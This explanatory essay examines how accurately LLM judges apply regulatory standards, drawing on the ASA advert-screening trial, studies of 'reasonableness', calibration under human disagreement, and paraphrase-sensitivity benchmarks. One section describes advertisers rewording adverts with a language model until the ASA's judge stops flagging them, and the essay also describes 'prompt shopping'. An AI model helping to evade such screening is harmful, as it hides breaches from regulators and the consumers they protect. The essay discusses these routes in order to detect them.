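Accuracy also depends on the base rate, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge in the table catches 65% of problem adverts and wrongly flags about 4% of compliant ones. If half the adverts were problem adverts, as with the ordinary promotions in Principle-Bench, the same error rates would give a precision of about 94% and an accuracy of about 80%. So the illustrative judge's accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 74% for Sarkar's judge on the Consumer Duty, does not mean it is the better judge, because most of the difference could come from the mix of adverts.

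Base rates can also be much lower. After rulings in 2023 against airlines' misleading "sustainable" and "eco-friendly" claims, the ASA monitored about 140,000 adverts and found five that were clearly non-compliant. A judge with the error rates in the table would catch about three of those five and wrongly flag about 5,700 other adverts. That is too many to review for three breaches, so a tool for such a rare breach needs a far lower rate of wrong flags, even if it then misses more. The true number of breaches may be higher, since the five are only those the ASA found.

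### Why the ASA still found the judge useful

The ASA argues that a precision of 40% is a worthwhile use of its experts' time, and that the judge found most of the problem adverts in a set too large for people to search by hand. The numbers in the illustration support this. Of the 390 adverts that the judge flagged, 156 have a problem. Experts who read 390 adverts at random would expect to find about 16, and would have to read about 3,900 to find 156.

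The judge should be compared with the ASA's earlier system, which relied on complaints from the public and limited manual searches. The trial found potentially problematic adverts that had drawn no complaints. An advert that the judge misses is no less likely to be detected than it was under the old system, as long as the public can still complain and the ASA still has staff to investigate.

A wrong flag also does little harm, because an expert reads the advert and clears it. The same error rates would be unacceptable if a website used the judge to block adverts automatically, because it would block 234 compliant adverts to stop 156 problem ones, about half of them borderline.

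The ASA plans to add its experts' feedback and more of its published guidance to the prompt, give more weight to adverts likely to do harm or reach many people, and try newer models. Models improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026, so a repeat of the trial would probably give better figures.

If the feedback comes mainly from reviews of flagged adverts, however, it will help reduce false alarms but will contain little about the breaches the judge misses. Precision would rise, but recall might fall. The ASA would detect the fall only if it kept sampling unflagged adverts, and it would need to test on adverts that had not been used to write the new prompt.

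### What the trial did not test

The trial is the strongest evidence so far on ordinary accuracy, because it used real adverts, a realistic base rate and the regulator's own experts. It did not test the judge's calibration or its robustness to paraphrasing and adversarial inputs.

Paraphrase robustness would take little work to check. Advertisers often run one campaign in many slightly different versions, and the ASA also plans to link adverts from the same campaign. Comparing the judge's verdicts on those versions would show how often a small change in wording reverses a verdict, and experts would need to read only the versions on which the verdicts differed. Linking the adverts would also show how much separate evidence the sample contains. If one campaign supplied 50 near-identical adverts, the ASA would learn little more from the judge's 50 verdicts than from one.

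The judge sorted adverts into flagged and unflagged, and the ASA sent every flagged advert to an expert. With a calibrated probability of a breach for each advert, the ASA's experts could start with the most likely breaches. The ASA could also sample unflagged adverts more heavily just below the cut-off, where most of the missed breaches probably are. The probabilities would have to be calibrated to the low base rate of breaches, because calibrating them on a balanced set would overstate the risk.

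The lack of an adversarial test matters more as advertisers learn how the ASA screens adverts. Law firms are already explaining the screening to them, for instance in Higgs LLP's *Is your advertising ready for the ASA's AI monitoring system?*. An advertiser could give the public rules and rulings to a language model and reword an advert until the model no longer flagged it. This would sometimes make the advert comply, for example by adding a missing ABV. But the advertiser might also leave the breach in place and add "please drink responsibly" to a promotion for unlimited drinks, or move a suggestion of sexual success from the text into the picture.

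If that worked, the advert would never reach an expert, because experts normally see only what the system flags. Regularly checking a random sample of unflagged adverts would be the best way to notice the problem, because rewording an advert doesn't change its chance of being sampled. Complaints would help too, since a disguised advert still has to appeal to the public to work.

### What the ASA and the FCA have said since

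The ASA's monitoring system processed 59.6 million adverts in 2025, up from 28 million in 2024 and above the target of 50 million, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. The ASA & CAP annual report for 2025 reports that 36 projects used the system, that AI tools now help to speed up formal investigations, and that the ASA plans studies like the alcohol trial for gambling and less healthy food.

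These totals measure activity and are a poor guide to whether the judge is right. Decision Marketing's *ASA AI tool kept tabs on 28m online ads in 12 months* reports that advertisers amended or withdrew 33,903 adverts in 2024, and that the ASA had used the system to identify 94% of them. In 2025 the system processed about twice as many adverts, but the number amended or removed fell to 22,383. The totals don't show whether the fall reflects better compliance, a different choice of topics or more missed breaches.

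The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* credits the system with all 22,383, whereas the annual report attributes them to the ASA's work as a whole. The article also links the system to 68 formal rulings, 23% of those the ASA published in 2025. These rulings are better evidence of the quality of the flags, because a formal ruling involves a full investigation.

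The ASA has also moved resources from complaints to proactive work. In 2012 it spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025 it was spending 45% on proactive work and 38% on complaints. Guy Parker, its chief executive, sees room to go further but warns against cutting complaints work too far or too fast. The judge's misses matter more as complaints work shrinks, because fewer staff remain to follow up what the public reports.

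The ASA states on its website that AI systems "cannot make the careful judgements required to regulate advertising effectively" and that its experts make the important decisions. Experts do decide on the adverts that the system flags. In the illustration, though, the judge's verdict is in practice final for most adverts, because it passes 5,610 of the 6,000 and experts look at those only if they are in the sample or someone complains.

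The FCA is considering a similar division of work. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) summarises a draft speech by the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, for a City of London dinner on 22 October 2026. Rathi suggested that AI agents could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and point out gaps or worrying details to staff. Human specialists would still judge possible market manipulation by AI and risks to the wider financial system. The draft gives no timetable. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports a broader plan for the FCA to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes sooner.

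*Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns* (Lyon, 2026) reports that Rathi argued at the same dinner against relying on more rules. He said that regulation and legislation respond too slowly to new threats, and called for a more fluid approach focused on results. That would leave the FCA with more evaluative standards to apply and fewer definite rules, but the ASA's trial found that an LLM judge does best on definite rules.

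An agent that reviews case files would need the same check for misses as the ASA's judge. If it left a worrying detail out of its summary, the specialist would make the final judgement without knowing about it. The FCA could estimate how often this happens by having staff read a random sample of files in full, including those where the agent found nothing.

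## Reasonableness in law: when people themselves disagree

The ASA could treat its own experts' view as correct because the ASA decides whether an advert breaks the code. When the law requires something to be "reasonable", the standard often depends at least partly on what ordinary people think, and their answers vary widely. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to people and to 26 language models. Most of the models' answers fell within the human range, but they were often more uniform than people's, and on a few questions they were far from the typical person's answer. Disagreement among people limits how accurate an LLM judge can be and changes what its stated confidence means.

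### Twenty-five questions without a correct answer

A shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no law fixes the number of minutes. Patel and colleagues asked about quantities like this, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how long a traffic stop should take. They took 13 questions from a survey by Kevin Tobia and wrote 12 more. Tobia had found that the amount people call reasonable tends to lie between what they think is average and what they think is ideal.

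The study recruited 500 people online. About half gave a reasonable amount for each question, and the rest gave an ideal amount, to check whether models leaned towards the ideal. Each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times per question, with a setting that let its answers vary. For each question, this produced up to 520 model answers to compare with about 250 human ones.

The study has no reference labels, because nobody can show that 24 hours' notice is correct and 36 hours is wrong. An accuracy score would need one correct number, such as the median, and would count most people's answers as errors. Comparing the distributions of human and model answers shows whether models reproduce both people's typical answer and their disagreement.

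Patel and colleagues told the models to give only a number, without reasoning. The results therefore reflect first impressions, and they can't show whether a model that worked through the arguments would give answers closer to people's or further from them. The people also answered quickly, averaging less than seven minutes for the whole survey, or about 16 seconds a question. Neither group had the facts of a case, which an LLM judge in real use would normally receive. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

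### Comparing spread, distribution and direction

Suppose five people answer a question with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 days, and a model gives 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16 over five runs. Both medians are 15. Patel and colleagues used three statistical tests, which would treat this example differently:

- The Brown–Forsythe test compares spread. It measures how far each answer is from its own group's median, on average. The figure is 6 days for the people and 0.4 for the model.
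- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. It takes the share of each group at or below every possible number of days and finds the largest gap between the two shares. At 10 days the shares are 40% of the people and none of the model's answers, and no gap is larger, so the result is 0.40.
- The Brunner–Munzel test compares direction. It estimates the probability that a random model answer is higher than a random human one, calculated in the same way as AUC. The result is 0.50, so the model leans neither way.

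In the real data, after a correction for 25 tests of each kind, models differed from people in spread on 20 questions, in distribution on 23 and in direction on 19. Many of these differences were moderate, and only four questions had a gap of 0.50 or more between the distributions. On two questions, about construction delays and a colleague's inappropriate comments, models and people did not differ significantly on any test.

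The counts may be too high because the tests treat every model answer as separate evidence. Twenty runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like 20 people. The sizes of the gaps are more informative:

| Question | People's median | Models' median | Largest gap between distributions | Probability that the model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 0.78 | 0.94 |
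| Ban on working for a competitor (non-compete clause) | 6 months | 12 months | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood that a polluting company pollutes again | 50% | 30% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

For immigrant detention, the models' median is nine times the human median, which makes it hard to accept Patel and colleagues' conclusion that no model average was wildly different from the human one. US law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a removal order, so the models may have recalled that rule when the question required a judgement.

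In all six rows, the models' answers favour the government or companies more than people's answers do. Patel and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, because they did not design the questions to detect it and other answers, such as those on product returns, do not clearly fit it.

### Uniform answers and whose views they resemble

Almost every model answer on a landlord's notice was 24 hours. Models also clustered at zero for a technology company's yearly data breaches and at $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park. On the permit, the typical distance from the median was $75 for people and $0 for models. Patel and colleagues describe this clustering as treating a standard like a rule.

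On some questions, models disagreed more than people did. For immigrant detention, the typical distance from the median was 60 days for models and 8 for people. A regulator therefore can't use disagreement among models, or among repeated runs, to estimate how much people disagree. If it did, it would conclude that the answer on landlord's notice was obvious and would overstate the dispute over detention. The study removed extreme answers before comparing them, so people probably disagreed more than the figures show.

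The models' overall pattern of answers resembled that of men more than women, white people more than non-white people, people over 44 more than younger people, and graduates more than people without a bachelor's degree. The differences were small. For example, the models' average cosine similarity was 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread, ranged from 0.10 for gender to 0.25 for education. Two bell-shaped distributions with a d of 0.25 overlap by about 90%.

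All four differences were statistically significant, but the tests compared thousands of simulated draws from the same few hundred people. With enough draws, almost any difference becomes significant. The human groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions. The finding is a reason to check whose views a judge reflects, but it is weak evidence that the judge would treat any group's view unfairly.

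### A ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement among people also affects verdicts, which LLM judges usually have to give instead of quantities. Suppose 60% of qualified people would call an advert misleading. A judge that returns "misleading" would agree with a randomly chosen one of them 60% of the time, compared with 40% for "not misleading", so even a more capable model could not exceed 60% agreement for this advert.

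For a whole test set, the ceiling is the average share of people in the majority. If 95% of people agree on half the adverts and 60% agree on the other half, the ceiling is 77.5%. A judge that scored 77% would look mediocre but could improve by only half a percentage point.

Two randomly chosen people would agree about the first advert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another without understanding the standard better than they do, as with the experts in AIReg-Bench.

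The ceiling disappears if the reference label is the majority verdict of a very large panel, because a judge can match that verdict every time. But if people split 60–40 on an advert, the majority verdict of three randomly chosen people would differ from the large panel's about 35% of the time. The three would be unanimous 28% of the time. AIReg-Bench uses three annotators per excerpt, so even a unanimous verdict there does not prove that a case is easy.

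*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how disagreement among human raters can make an LLM judge look better than the raters. It reanalyses human ratings of software texts, including 1,163 short summaries of computer code. On summaries where three people gave three different scores for content, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was about zero among the people but 0.41 to 0.45 between GPT-4-turbo and their median score.

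The researchers then tested a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater and compared that rater with the other two on summaries where those two disagreed. The held-out rater appeared to lead the others by 0.39 to 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 to 0.30 in the same comparison. Selecting cases where two raters disagree guarantees that those two will score badly against each other, so anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison.

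Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below a comparable human. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges. These were software tasks, but the same check would suit a legal benchmark, which could report contested and uncontested cases separately and compare the judge with a held-out person on each.

### What a confidence of 95% can mean

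Take 100 adverts, each of which 60% of qualified people would call misleading. Two LLM judges return "misleading" every time, one with 95% confidence and the other with 60%. Which is better calibrated depends on the reference label:

| Reference label | Accuracy of both judges | ECE of the judge at 95% | ECE of the judge at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of the majority | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Verdict of one randomly chosen person | about 0.60 | about 0.35 | about 0 |

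Measuring calibration against majority labels makes a judge that correctly reports disagreement look worse than one that understates it. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this using pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether one sentence followed from the other. An ideal classifier that reported the exact share of people behind each answer had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.25 against the majority. An ordinary trained model had an ECE of 0.14, even though it was less accurate and was not given the shares.

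Recalibrating the ordinary model with a method similar to Platt scaling cut its ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance directly for each case. With only two possible verdicts, the distance is the gap between the stated probability and the share of people who agree. It is 0.35 for the judge that gave 95% and 0 for the judge that gave 60%.

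A confidence figure therefore needs to specify what it is the probability of. The probability that a qualified person would call an advert misleading can be very different from the probability that the regulator would rule against it. The judge at 95% might be right about the regulator but badly wrong about how many qualified people would call the advert misleading.

### Letting the majority or the regulator settle the label

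The case for a single label is that regulators have to reach a decision. An advert either runs or does not, and a firm can't comply with a verdict of "60% misleading". Once a regulator has ruled, the firm must follow the ruling, whatever share of the public agrees with it.

In November 2017 the ASA decided that adverts describing part-fibre broadband as "fibre" were unlikely to mislead. The High Court rejected a challenge from CityFibre, a wholesale provider of full-fibre services, according to SCL's *High Court rejects judicial review against the ASA over broadband advertising* (2019). The law firm Lewis Silkin objected that consumers should not be left in ignorance just because they did not understand the advantage of full fibre. People could still argue that the ASA was wrong, but its decision provided a clear label for testing whether an LLM judge applied the ASA's position.

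A regulator's judgement is a better basis for the label than the view of most consumers. Under *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the EU law on unfair commercial practices, the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", and courts and authorities must use their own judgement. Surveys can inform that judgement. In the CityFibre case, according to the law reporter ICLR (2019), the ASA was free to consider research on what consumers knew. The court also approved of the ASA starting from the knowledge of an average member of the group that the advert targets, a starting point quoted in Computing's *CityFibre advertising standards complaint over fibre broadband rejected*.

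In the US, labelling an advert by how most people read it can even give the wrong result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a seller whose advert conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers is liable if one is false. If 40% of reasonable readers took Harbour Coin for a savings account, the advert could be deceptive even though most readers understood it correctly. However, the FTC does not count every misreading. A bakery is not liable just because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

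So labellers need to know whether they are reporting their own impression or applying the law. Readers might split 60–40 on what an advert means, while nearly all lawyers agree that the split makes it unlawful.

A ruling can settle which label is correct, but a new kind of advert has no ruling yet. The tester has to ask experts to predict it, and they may disagree as much as anyone else.

### Keeping the disagreement in the label

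When people split 60–40 on whether something is misleading, recording the split instead of the majority verdict shows a regulator that the case is contested and lets a test penalise an LLM judge for false certainty. But the split alone does not show why people disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking each person to mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

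Two panels can both split 60–40 for different reasons when each member has to pick one verdict. On one panel, everyone thinks both verdicts are defensible and leans slightly towards one. On the other, 60% think only "misleading" is defensible and 40% think only "not misleading" is. The ordinary label is the same for both panels, but members of the first could accept either ruling, while any ruling would seem plainly wrong to many members of the second.

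The difference can affect which judge a firm buys. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The judge they picked using the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for a comment to have several reasonable ratings.

The main objection is that some disagreement is just error. A labeller who misses the risk warning adds to the disagreement without expressing a view about fairness, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell error from real differences of opinion. Large panels of lawyers are also expensive, and models can't yet reliably replace them. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models trained to predict how much people's ratings of a text would vary achieved correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.45 with the real variation.

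Separate labels for each part of the standard would make the disagreement easier to interpret. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined 21 cases in which people disagreed about which of two answers was better. Seven raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time, but on individual attributes of the answers 92.8% of the time. If legal labellers did the same, two lawyers who disagreed about "fair" might agree that an advert's fees were clear and its risks understated, and differ only over how much each point mattered. An error about the facts would instead appear as a disagreement on one part. However, the sample was small and did not involve legal standards.

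Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off, the share of people who must call a text toxic before a system acts, as a matter of policy. A regulator would have to choose a similar cut-off for "misleading", because even a perfect record of how people's judgments split doesn't determine where it should be.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model settling on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people normally decide what it means. They argue that people should make such choices openly.

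One example is a US insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, one of the judges in the case, asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT said without qualification that the installation counted, although other prompts could produce the opposite answer. "Landscaping" can mean changing how land looks or maintaining its plants, among other things, but ChatGPT's answer presented one reading as a fact about English. A court would ordinarily compare the possible readings and defend its choice in a public judgment that others could criticise or appeal.

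Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models settle ambiguous terms differently from people. One model can apply the same reading to a huge number of cases, users tend to take its answer as final, and there may be no identifiable author to challenge. Agreement among models would not solve the problem, because it could make a contested reading look like the only one. The near-unanimous answer of 24 hours for a landlord's notice may be an example.

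Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. The ASA could not hold a debate over each of 6,000 adverts. The reasons behind human decisions can also be hidden. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The human judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, although this was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, much as law students had. Posner and Saran point out that whether this makes GPT-4o a better or worse judge depends on an old dispute about how closely courts should stick to legal rules.

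A model might even help expose hidden choices. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions by language models to repeat three published experiments on ordinary people's legal judgements. The models reproduced several patterns that depart from legal textbooks. For example, their judgements of carelessness depended more on what other people usually do than on weighing costs against benefits. Arbel suggests that courts use such results as a reference point rather than the final word. A court that departed from the ordinary view would then have to explain why.

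However, Arbel found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. For example, a court that took the models' answer of 90 days on the detention question as the ordinary view would have been wrong by a factor of nine. If it then explained why it was departing from that view, it would have been responding to an opinion that few people held.

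Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one way to leave hard choices to people. A content-moderation system applies several rewordings of the same policy to each case, and when the verdicts conflict, it sends the case to the people who write the policy. This works only when rewording the policy changes the model's verdict. On a question like the landlord's notice, the model might return the same answer under every rewording, and the system would not send the case to the policy writers even though people disagree about it.

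## Rewording the question: insurance disputes and the JudgeSense benchmark

Conflicting verdicts on reworded versions of a policy help find contested cases only if the conflict comes from the case itself. An LLM judge may also change its verdict because of word order or the position of a "not", even when people would all agree. In a study of insurance disputes, 15 language models gave one verdict on all nine forms of a question in only 9 of 2,070 cases. Later studies that subtracted the random variation in a judge's verdicts mostly found smaller effects, and one found no effect in the most capable model it tested. None of them used a regulatory standard such as "fair" or "not misleading".

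### The text, the instruction and the form of the question

Paraphrasing the item, such as a firm's advert, tests whether firms get the same verdict for the same offer. Paraphrasing the instruction tests whether the prompt's writer unintentionally influenced the verdict. Some studies also change the form of the question, for example by reordering the possible answers. Another way is to ask "Is this advert not misleading?" instead of "Is this advert misleading?", which keeps the same standard but swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no".

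When a test changes the form of the question, the tester must convert the answers back into verdicts before comparing them. A judge may fail this test because it handles negation badly, yet still give consistent verdicts to a regulator that always asks the plain question. The most alarming figures on paraphrase robustness come from changes of form, so they are weak evidence about ordinary rewording.

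### Nine forms of an insurance question

In the landscaping case, Judge Kevin Newsom argued that language models can show how ordinary people use words, because developers train them on an enormous range of text. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested that argument with 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies, putting each one to 15 models in nine forms. An earlier study had collected answers to the scenarios from more than 1,300 people.

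In one scenario, Steve's policy covers accessories in or on his car, and an accident damages his satnav. The model has to decide whether Steve is covered, given how ordinary speakers understand "accessory". The table lists shortened versions of the nine questions, along with the verdicts of an imaginary model that ignores the scenario and always answers "yes" or "A".

| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Verdict of the model that always answers "yes" or "A" |
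|---|---|---|
| Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes | Covered |
| Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes | Covered |
| Is Steve not covered? | No | Not covered |
| Do you agree that Steve is covered? | Yes | Covered |
| Do you agree that Steve is not covered? | No | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that Steve is covered? | No | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that Steve is not covered? | Yes | Covered |
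| A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A | Covered |
| A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B | Not covered |

The imaginary model splits five to four on every scenario. One of the smallest models in the study, an instruction-tuned Llama with a billion parameters, split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios and answered "covered" every time on the plain question. So changing the form of the question can expose a judge that always gives the same answer, while the same judge would get a perfect score on ordinary paraphrases.

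As a group, the models gave the same verdict on all nine forms about as often as nine coin tosses would all land the same way, which is about once in 256 attempts, or about eight times in 2,070. The better models were more consistent than that. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine forms in 68 of the 138 scenarios, while coin tosses would do so in about five. For two forms picked at random, GPT-4's verdicts matched 69% of the time.

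In 63 scenarios, GPT-4 departed from its usual verdict on only one form of the question. That form was probably often the double negative, "Do you disagree that Steve is not covered?", which shifted GPT-4's probabilities more than any other. Without it, GPT-4 would still be inconsistent on at least 70 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues also set aside the four forms that caused the most reversals. Across all 15 models, the verdicts on the remaining five were unanimous in only 33% of cases.

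GPT-4 matched people best on the plain yes-or-no question. With that wording, its probabilities predicted the majority's answer 83% of the time, while always predicting "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers used people's answers to choose the probability cut-off, so a user without those answers would probably get less accurate predictions.

One of GPT-4's errors shows how a prompt can steer the verdict. Belinda fills an upstairs bath with paint to dip her sculptures, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did. The prompt asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bath is plainly one. People may have rejected the claim because paint is not water, but the prompt did not draw attention to that.

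Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone varies the question until the model gives the answer they want. This is a serious risk in court, where each side could present its own query. A regulator can largely avoid it by fixing and publishing its prompt. But a firm that runs its own LLM judge before publication could easily settle on the prompt wording that passes the most adverts.

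### Two thousand paraphrases of each contract question

The nine forms are few enough for a reader to check by eye. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested far more wordings, as Purushothama and colleagues describe. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from earlier work. Choi then compared the probabilities that various models gave to the two possible answers, and found that they depended considerably on the wording.

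The paraphrases changed the facts, the question and the disputed term together, so they combine item and instruction paraphrase. Purushothama and colleagues say that some also changed the wording fairly heavily. Paraphrasing a disputed term is especially risky because a near-synonym may cover different things. If the policy covers "landscaping" and the paraphrase says "garden work", a different answer about the trampoline could be correct.

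*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reports how widely the answers spread but not how often the verdict flips, which is what matters legally. If a model's probability of "covered" ranges from 0.55 to 0.95 over the 2,000 paraphrases, the spread is wide but the verdict is always "covered". If the probability ranges only from 0.45 to 0.55, the spread is narrow but the verdict may flip on half of the paraphrases. Choi's result shows that wording affects the models' probabilities, but a regulator can't tell from it how many verdicts would change.

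### How much of the sensitivity is real

GPT-4 was the only model in the insurance study with extensive tuning, and it was already old. The other 14 had little or no training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose such models because Newsom argued that a vast amount of training text is enough. Their results are good evidence against that argument, but they don't show how a current model would do. In a 2026 follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues cite, Petersen and two colleagues found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but still did not track people's answers well.

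Negated questions are also hard for people. Someone who answers "no" to "Is Steve not covered?" may mean that he is covered or that he isn't. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that the double negative is complex even for human readers. The people in the earlier study answered only a plain question. Without human answers to all nine forms, we can't tell how much of the models' inconsistency comes from the questions being confusing.

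A broader objection, from Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Flaw or Artifact?*, is that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options without reading its actual answer. Other methods search the answer for an exact phrase, and mark a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases it differently. A new prompt can therefore appear to change a model's answer when it has changed only the phrasing.

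Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six question sets, using 12 versions of the prompt for each set. When they scored by comparing probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of school science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When an LLM judge compared the same model's answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.005.

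That is strong evidence that scoring inflated some earlier findings. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of 300 questions, and on 27% of them the answer was right under some of the 12 prompts and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. The study did not measure how often a model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated, so some of these changes may have been random.

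The objection explains little of the insurance result. Purushothama and colleagues did score models by the probability of the first word, but they also read all 1,242 written answers from one large Llama model and found only 14 that may not have fit the question. Hua and colleagues make the measurements more stable by adding an LLM judge, but they test it only on comparing an answer with a known correct one. This leaves a gap in the objection that matters for regulators, because a judge applying an evaluative standard has no known correct answer to compare with.

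### Subtracting the judge's disagreement with itself

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how stable the judge itself is. They tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge read an item four times, twice with one wording of the instruction and twice with another. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Both call for a YES or NO, and each answer means the same under either wording, so the test excludes the negated forms that complicate the insurance study.

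The basic measure, the Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS), is the same as paraphrase agreement, the share of items that get the same verdict both times. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate it once for the two different wordings and once for repeats of an identical wording. The difference is the cost of rewording:

ΔJSS = JSS for different wordings − JSS for identical wording

The subtraction is needed because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that LLM judges often agreed poorly with their own earlier ratings on identical prompts. Forcing a judge to give the same rating every time lowered its agreement with people. Several judges in JudgeSense contradicted themselves on more than a quarter of the items in one task, even at temperature 0, which should largely prevent a model from varying its answers.

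Suppose a judge checks 100 adverts twice. It gives the same verdict on 96 when the question is worded identically both times, and on 88 when the question is reworded. Its ΔJSS is 0.88 − 0.96 = −0.08, so rewording the question changes eight more verdicts per 100 than repeating it does.

Comparing two invented judges shows a weakness in the correction. For both, rewording reverses the usual verdict on the same 10 of 100 adverts. The steady judge always gives its usual verdict, while the noisy judge does so only 80% of the time. When the wording is identical, the noisy judge gives the same verdict twice on 68% of adverts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). On the 10 reversed adverts, its verdicts on the two wordings match only 32% of the time.

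| | Steady judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on identical wording | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Same verdict on different wordings | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| ΔJSS | −0.10 | −0.04 |

A firm that reworded its request would get a different verdict on 36 adverts from the noisy judge and 10 from the steady judge, yet the noisy judge has the better ΔJSS. Random variation hides the effect of the wording because rewording can't reduce agreement as much when the judge already gives different verdicts on the same request. In the real data, one version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash gave 37% of summaries a different score after a rewording, but its ΔJSS on that task was only −0.002 because its score also changed on 37% of repeats.

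Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret ΔJSS when a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of items. They set this limit after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered self-agreement to 86.4% and hid the whole effect. The rule excluded 11 of the 98 judge-task pairs for which they could calculate ΔJSS.

A reversed verdict is equally unwelcome to a firm whether wording or chance caused it, so a regulator should also look at the uncorrected agreement. The correction shows which cause to fix. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces random variation, but it won't remove a consistent response to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yagubyan that repeated each evaluation 50 times. For two judges from one provider, equivalent prompts still changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

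### Results by task

The four tasks use collections that people had already labelled. Judges decided whether a statement was true, how coherent a summary was, which of two passages better answered a medical query, and which of two chatbot responses was better. The table includes only judges whose answers were consistent enough.

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Judges included | Average ΔJSS |
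|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factuality | 250 | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference | 130 | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| Relevance | 250 | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

Rewording therefore changed about 18 more coherence scores per 100 than repetition did, and about six more factuality verdicts per 100. Rigid scoring cannot explain the coherence result, because less than 1% of each judge's answers on that task were unreadable.

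Coherence is the closest of the four to an evaluative standard, since no single fact settles how well a summary holds together. But most of its extra instability comes from the five-point scale, which gives a score more ways to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues regrouped the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average ΔJSS shrank to −0.074. That is about 1.3 times the figure for factuality, compared with three times on the full scale. Many of the score changes were also only one point.

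This gives regulators a reason to be careful with compliance scores from 1 to 5, such as those in AIReg-Bench. A firm is likely to object if rewording the prompt turns its 4 into a 3, especially if 4 is the pass mark. A pass-or-fail verdict would change less often, but the judge's underlying assessment would be no more stable. Its estimate of the chance that an advert complies could fall from 95% to 55% after a rewording, and the advert would still pass.

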